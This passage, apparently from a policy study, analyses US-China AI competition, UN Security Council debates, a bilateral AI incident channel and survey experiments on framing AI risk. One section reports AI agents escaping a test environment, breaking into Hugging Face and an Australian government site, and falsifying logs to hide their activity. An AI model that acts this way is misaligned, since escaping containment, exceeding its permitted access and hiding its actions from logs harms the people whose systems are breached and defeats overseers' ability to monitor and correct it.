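Abiri attacks the broader belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the game between two states, a shorter lead reduces the prize for racing alone. If that prize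 falls from 4 to 3 while the shared loss c is 2, a state needs to believe there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, instead of more than one in two.

Abiri's evidence on innovation is less convincing. He argues that investment flows towards regulated markets and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla. But private investment in AI in the United States, which has few federal rules, was $109 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's. That makes it hard to claim that investors prefer regulation, although it doesn't show that regulation drives them away, because large capital markets and established technology companies explain much of the US lead.

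Other critics say that racing harms the armed forces it is supposed to strengthen. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that during the arms race with the Soviet Union, American engineers worked out how much risk the public should accept from nuclear power. They think AI companies now use a supposed race with China to avoid such limits, and that armed forces that adopt unreliable models will give their enemies weaknesses to exploit. But the nuclear precedent is mixed, because the American weapons programme also exposed soldiers and people living near its test sites to radiation.

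Supporters of the national security frame answer that it can produce safeguards that other arguments have not. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, published Mahmood's (2026) *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Mahmood rejects "safetyism" but asks for independent testing of the most capable models, better protection against theft and plans for an AI-enabled biological attack. Some of these measures would benefit every country. He also agrees with Abiri that leads in AI don't last long, estimating that models anyone can download catch up with the best ones in three months on average. Abiri concludes that speed isn't worth the risk, while Mahmood concludes that the government must prepare sooner and keep technology away from adversaries.

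The record up to late 2026 partly supports each side. The executive branch used the race with China to justify removing one set of duties and opposing others, as Abiri would predict. Testing continued, as supporters of the national security frame would predict, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. But model weights are still poorly protected, even though concern about Chinese spying should have made their protection the easiest goal to achieve. Mahmood wrote in May 2026 that no major AI company could stop a capable state from stealing its best models. Aschenbrenner had made the same complaint almost two years earlier.

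Mahmood's strategy also shows how the same frame can help or harm cooperation. He wants the United States to require foreign adversaries to prove, by technical means, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. Those methods could also verify an agreement between rivals. But he also asks for tools to "track, assess, and potentially disable" dangerous foreign AI projects. A Chinese official who read both proposals would have good reason to fear that the United States would use inspections to choose which projects to disable.

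## AI at the Security Council and between Washington and Beijing, 2025–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about dangerous incidents involving AI. The agreement includes no inspections, so it avoids the suspicion that Mahmood's proposals would raise. Two days before the announcement, the head of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger humanity. American officials had proposed the agreement before the Council met, so his warning could not have prompted the proposal.

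### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence every year but don't prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can bind governments or companies.

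Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres values the panel because it gives all countries the same evidence to work from. In the game between two states, this could bring governments' estimates of the shared loss closer together. But in February 2026 the United States, which has the most capable models, was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. Its rejection of the panel makes a common report less useful for reaching agreement.

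The Security Council also continued to discuss AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the main event of South Korea's month in the Council presidency. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members worried about military misuse and unequal access but disagreed over whether governance should be central or national. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralized control of AI by international bodies.

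### AI agents break into outside systems

The danger became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during similar tests.

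The Australian government was among the victims. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read non-public files. The site held health statistics, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

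Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, whereas China would have had more. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an AI agent in its critical infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. No such accident between the two countries is publicly known.

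### The Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. It was the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, which Stanciuc cites.

Trump had stated the American position at the General Assembly the day before. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he promised to encourage AI and to watch it closely through the Department of Justice.

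Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity and that no nation could manage it alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the most important decisions should not be left to laboratories in San Francisco. He said competing countries had cooperated before over powerful new technologies and should do so again.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was more optimistic about defence. His company had used AI to fight off the agents, and The Indian Express reports that it chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards against attackers can therefore also hinder defenders. The episode also fits poorly with the idea of a contest between two national camps, because an American company used Chinese AI to defend itself against another American company's agents.

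Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, criticised the companies most sharply. He told ambassadors that AI firms admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions, and he called for licensing of the most capable models. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio argued that they could because they were not trapped in a race. A company can slow down without a treaty, but licences might be more effective than his appeal to the companies because they could also bind competitors.

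The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, responded differently. Kratsios said that nobody could govern a technology they didn't understand, and that the Council should help countries build their own expertise instead of creating "a global regulatory scheme". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said development and security should get equal weight. He was more welcoming than Kratsios, but his reported remarks contained no specific commitment.

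Neither The Indian Express nor The Times of Israel mentions any resolution or statement adopted at the meeting. The United States could have vetoed a finding that AI threatened international peace, and it had just said it opposed global control. In 2014, by contrast, it had promoted the resolution on Ebola.

The Council held another open debate on 24 November, on conflict resolution and technological change. Guterres asked for common standards for the most advanced AI, shared methods of checking its risks, independent oversight, and negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak reports that he emphasized three dangers: AI in warfare, disinformation, and an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. Loss of control over AI systems, the main subject in September, was not one of the three.

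The Council had also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September. It has debated AI repeatedly without creating a way to act on what it hears, and the title of a study from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Aware but Unwired*, describes it well.

### A channel for AI incidents

On Sunday 20 September, three days before the Council met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks on trade and AI at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

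Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident channel before the leaders met.

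The White House calls the two governments' new dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text, published a day later, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and attributes the American name to Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the administration applies it to AI in general. The different names would matter only if one government later claimed that an incident involved a system too ordinary to report.

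Neither text defines an incident. Bessent's proposal and The Times of Israel's account limit the system to incidents that affect national security, but the published sentence does not. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. As of early December, the United States had no such federal law, and reports under California's law go to the state government.

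The missing definition could make the channel dangerous as well as weak. Suppose a government finds a rival's AI agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If the rival sends an alert after 80% of accidents and falsely claims an accident after 20% of attacks, an alert lowers the government's estimate to about 14%. Silence raises it to about 73%, so an accident that the rival considered too minor to report would look like an attack. If the rival instead claimed an accident after every attack, an alert would raise the estimate slightly, to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the channel can reassure a government only if both sides know which incidents call for an alert and rarely lie about them.

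### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House promised another exchange by November, which the Chinese text said would take place in November. On 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry gave no date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

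Trump and Xi discussed AI during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions. This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account says the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that this account doesn't mention limits on military systems.

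Even Bessent's version leaves open whether a human would approve each strike or a whole campaign in advance. A commander who has seconds to decide may also accept whatever the machine recommends. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Shenzhen meeting doesn't seem to have been the promised exchange, because five days later a caption to Abiri's article in Caixin still described the exchange as due in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. No report that the exchange took place had emerged by early December, so it is unclear whether the governments missed their first deadline or met privately.

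### American policy after the summit

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, although outside auditors would be an improvement if the companies let them see enough.

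The accord was aimed at a domestic audience and contained no demands of China. Companies' warnings and the summer's break-ins had put pressure on Trump to act, and a voluntary accord let him respond while still opposing regulation. In early October he chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An intelligence official is likely to pay more attention to hostile states and stolen models than to dangers all countries share.

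The administration continued to compete with China in the same weeks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump told the APEC summit that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, but he again opposed any "globalist regulation".

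### How China frames AI

Chinese officials combine all three frames. Fu's phrase about giving equal weight to development and security is a standard formula in Chinese policy. On development, a government plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. On security, rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must register their models before release. These rules protect both chatbot users and the Communist Party's control over information.

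Abroad, China more often presents AI as a global issue. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's measured tone in September with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears for humanity.

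In presenting AI as a global risk, China is also complaining about the United States. Its proposals treat exclusion from technology as one of the dangers, along with accidents and misuse. A commerce ministry spokesperson said on 1 December that American rules on chips and overseas computing power were meant to suppress China's AI industry, HK01 reported. Rabitz's theory predicts this position for a state that does not lead in a technology. China is strong enough in AI to want both a say in writing the rules and an end to the American controls.

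China's calls for global governance have so far come with few commitments. It promised in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and agreed in 2026 to the incident channel. It has not publicly offered to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or to limit its most capable models if others do the same. Its strictest rules are domestic, and it can change them whenever it wants.

Some people in Beijing appear to want more. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. The commentary proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Such rules would constrain China too, and they are more specific than anything Bessent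 has described. But the commentary is not an offer from Beijing, and as long as the United States rejects global rules, China can call for them without having to show which ones it would accept.

### What caused the channel?

The dates rule out the Council meeting as the origin of the American proposal, though they don't rule out earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
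| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace of development |
| 20 September | The United States proposes mutual alerts in its trade talks with China |
| 22 September | Trump rejects global control of AI at the General Assembly |
| 23 September | AI executives and Bengio brief the Security Council |
| 25 September | The White House announces the channel and dialogue |
| 16 November | The United States restricts Chinese use of foreign data centres |
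| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | Guterres asks the Council for direct channels between states |

Global declarations do not appear to have caused the channel. Governments had been signing them since Bletchley in 2023 without producing such a channel, only two countries take part in this one, and Bessent described the threat as one to national security rather than to humanity. Trump rejected global control two days after his officials had proposed the alerts, so his administration evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions. Guterres's appeal for direct channels came two months later.

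Still, warnings may have had an indirect effect. Amodei's essay and other public appeals came shortly before the talks, and American officials knew that the Council was about to discuss AI. The 2024 talks in Geneva had also made diplomats on both sides familiar with the subject. Officials who needed an idea in September 2026 could have taken one from these sources, but the internal papers that could show whether they did are not public.

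The incidents explain the timing better. If they were the cause, the proposal should have come after July and dealt with accidents by autonomous systems, and it did both. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorized access to a system in the other country is a likely trigger for an alert, which closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. But the incidents don't explain why the response was so limited. Bengio pointed to the same events when he asked for licences, while the Trump administration proposed only that the two governments warn each other.

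An explanation based on each state's own security predicts that limit. Each government would want to avoid an accidental war, but neither would accept restrictions on its best models or stop trying to win. The channel provides for sharing information but imposes no restrictions, and the tighter export controls followed within two months. The two countries' armed forces also made similar efforts unrelated to AI. They discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI alert system fits that pattern. It is also a case of positive linkage, since other countries would suffer too if an accident started a war.

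But both governments already had an interest in avoiding accidental war in 2024 and 2025, when they created no such channel. The incidents probably made that interest more urgent by showing that an AI system could break into a foreign computer without orders. The interest then determined what the governments were willing to do. On this account, the national security frame allowed cooperation but limited it to a measure that didn't affect the race.

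The summit may be a simpler reason the proposal came that week. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes the talks of 20 September as preparing possible agreements for the leaders to announce. Leaders want results from such meetings, and a promise to communicate is easy to make. The same summit produced tariff reductions, coal sales and two pandas for an American zoo. If the channel was mainly something to announce, the governments would have had little reason to define its details quickly, and they had published none by early December.

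The balance of power may have helped too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, believes that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. This difficulty is similar to the one Sears describes. The United States and China now agree that some AI accidents endanger them both, but neither has put that danger above its rivalry with the other.

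The channel could still become more valuable than the reasons for creating it suggest if the governments agreed on what to report and then reported incidents that embarrassed them. An American warning about an escaped model, for example, would reveal a failure at a leading company and perhaps something about the model's abilities. A government that sent such a warning would give up a real advantage, and neither had publicly done so by early December 2026.

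## Survey experiments on how frames move public opinion

The US–China incident channel followed a summer of break-ins, public warnings and summit preparations, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed. A survey experiment can separate such causes. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text about the same danger, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, party and fear of China, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the likely cause.

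Chance affects group averages less when the groups are larger. If individual answers have a standard deviation of s and each of two groups has n people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A difference smaller than about twice this standard error could easily be due to chance. On a five-point scale with s = 1.15, that threshold is about 0.16 points for groups of 440 and about 0.73 points for groups of 20.

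These experiments leave out much of what determines a frame's effect in politics. The participants are usually ordinary citizens, who can make restraint easier or harder for a leader to defend at home but cannot sign a treaty. They typically read one message, without an opponent's reply, and answer questions minutes later. Leaders may repeat a frame for years, which could strengthen its effect, while their rivals promote a competing frame, which could cancel it.

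### The nation, the arms race and common humanity

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) came closest to testing the global and national security frames against each other. In June 2018, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study. All of them read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read an additional text.

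The pro-national text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted more investment to keep the United States ahead. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race text warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, leading to accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

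The "common humanity" text repeated that warning about accidents word for word but cited the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if people managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The averages below are calculated from the answer shares in the appendix and exclude the 12 to 16% who answered "I don't know".

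| Text | People | Military investment | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Pro-national | 505 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Arms race | 493 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Only the arms-race text had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment by 0.19 points. The study's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes this as a 27% fall in agreement, which readers could mistake for 27 percentage points. The share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

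Even this effect is uncertain. It is only slightly larger than the 0.16 points that chance could produce in groups of this size. The experiment also included six comparisons with the control group (three texts, each tested on two statements). If the texts had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance test about one time in four (1 − 0.95⁶).

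The common humanity text was a weak version of the global security frame, so its result doesn't show that talk of humanity does nothing. It contained no call for states to act together, and it ended on a hopeful note. The Musk quotation, by contrast, put the blame on competition between nations, which is what people were asked to support in the question about military investment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would expect that difference to matter.

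The pro-national text didn't raise support for military investment either. The control group had already read about a race with China, so every group saw the national security frame. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when most people had much less experience with AI.

Respondents did not see investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between their answers on the two was −0.05 overall and −0.12 among those who read the arms-race text. In a separate question, they gave an average chance of 48% that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values. If a government saw a 48% chance that its rival would show restraint, that would be just below the level needed for it to show restraint itself in the game between two states when c is 2.

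### Later experiments on AI

Two more recent experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, tried to increase American support for international cooperation on AI. The first asked people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The second asked them to imagine being president and to decide whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough. Neither exercise changed attitudes significantly, but samples this small could detect only a very large effect.

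Support for cooperation also had little room to grow, because the statements were easy to accept. On a seven-point scale, agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6, and agreement that a joint project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. In the attack scenario, 90% of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for cooperation. General support for cooperation evidently did not stop people from authorizing a strike when they faced a frightening rival.

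A pilot study used the same attack scenario with 42 members of an online community interested in AI risk. Those who considered the scenario put the chance that the United States and China would allow mutual inspections within a century at 28%, compared with 23% in the control group. For a joint pause, the estimates were 19% and 13%, respectively. A combined test of four such questions gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 4% of the time. However, participants were asked how likely cooperation was, not whether they supported it, and a group this small and unusual is a poor guide to public opinion.

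Larger studies suggest that frames can affect opinion on AI, though warnings about human survival may not be the most effective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that in message tests with 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. A campaign that needs voters might therefore do better to talk about jobs. But a message that does little to move public opinion can still reach leaders. The sentence about extinction appeared in speeches by Sunak and von der Leyen.

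A message on a side issue can also move opinion on regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested different descriptions of AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive descriptions lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing its adoption.

The national security frame may move opinion on foreign policy in general more than Zhang and Dafoe found it did on military AI. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about the threat from China shifted Republicans' and Democrats' foreign-policy preferences in parallel, whoever delivered them. The shared threat did not significantly reduce the parties' dislike of each other.

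*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI supported military AI more, contrary to its hypothesis. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that warnings increase support. One possible explanation is that people who call AI risky mainly mean that it is important. If so, a warning meant to show how much everyone could lose from AI could also make winning the AI race seem more valuable.

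### The same proposals in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments on AI, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The experiment varied the proposed policy rather than the description of the danger. In December 2025, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals with randomly chosen features. A proposal could favour safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and operate nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a proposal.

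Safety had the largest effect, making a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than innovation did. Proposals also did better with government rather than company control and with international rather than national rules, but these effects were only about a quarter as large. Support for international rules was clearer for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. China was also the only country where the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The American and Chinese governments would matter most to an agreement, yet their publics were the least interested in international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to the two countries' lead in AI, much as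 Rabitz expects states that own a technology to resist controls. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to choose an answer that seemed to favour limits on their government.

People who considered AI riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Political ideology made little difference. A frame that convinced people of the danger might increase support for safety rules, but the experiment did not randomize those beliefs, so it is uncertain whether they caused the preference. National rules could satisfy even a strong preference for safety.

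### Climate change as a security or health problem

Researchers have tested similar frames on climate change for longer. Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) gave 1,127 Americans an article that presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security problem. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some of those who doubted or dismissed climate change, the group that supporters of security language hope to win over.

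Making people hopeful does not always increase their support for policy. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) ran two experiments, with 1,675 participants in total, that justified climate policy by its benefits for jobs and innovation, communities or health. None of these justifications reliably increased support compared with the usual argument about climate risks, although some earlier studies had found that such reframing worked. Neither experiment tested a security frame.

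A much larger experiment also found small effects. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 psychological exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the exercises made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. A change in what people say they support is therefore weak evidence that they will act differently, even when both are measured in the same people on the same day.

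### How the wording of polls changes the answer

Polls have no control group, but comparing them shows how much the answer options affect the results. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important. Another 34% called it somewhat important, so the two results are closer than 72% and 43% suggest.

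Unlike those two polls, a Gallup survey asked what people would give up for that lead. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if this slowed development. The question about rules did not mention China, and mentioning it might have made slower development less attractive.

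The polling company Change Research mentioned China in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. He gives no percentage, so we can't tell how much mentioning China reduced support. In the company's survey a year earlier, majorities wanted both stricter rules at home and slower Chinese progress. Many voters therefore worry about the race with China but still want safeguards.

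*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI regulation, shows how poll results depend on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on a local data centre. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The table compares some of the poll's other choices with those in the Gallup survey and a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026.

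| Poll | More popular choice | Less popular choice |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards: 66% | Ban on more powerful AI: 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on more powerful AI: 63% | No regulation: 17% |
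| Fox News | Coordinate AI rules with other countries: 51% | Act independently: 49% |

Support for safety rules stays much the same under most changes of wording, but support for international cooperation depends on how the question is asked. Participants in the two small experiments overwhelmingly agreed with statements in favour of a joint project. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating rules and acting independently, they split almost evenly. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred independence. Gallup found more support for working with others, but it asked about developing AI with "allies and friendly countries", which is very different from asking about an agreement with China.

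Public opinion also depends on beliefs about rival countries. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other countries developing them first, which resembles the choice in an assurance game. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, so Trump's claim of a large American lead had apparently not persuaded most people. A public that believes its country is behind may be less willing to slow down.

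### What national security officials believe

Voters influence these decisions only indirectly, so officials' views may matter more. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

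When respondents named the top three threats from advanced AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually giving up control to AI. This ranking fits the national security frame, but respondents also took a shared danger seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was at least as high as the level they considered acceptable. A majority (54%) expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely.

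If these answers are typical, many American officials already believe AI is dangerous, so a declaration that only repeated the warning would add little. One that gave them reason to expect Chinese restraint might have more effect.

The sample may not be typical, though. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, funded the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Respondents included academics and former officials as well as people now in government. The survey also did not test different frames, so it cannot show how respondents formed their views or whether describing AI differently would change them.

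Respondents generally preferred more caution but had little confidence that institutions could provide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents saw no mechanism for acting on a warning that people were losing control of an AI system. Persuading an official of the danger may therefore change little until someone has the authority to respond to such a warning.
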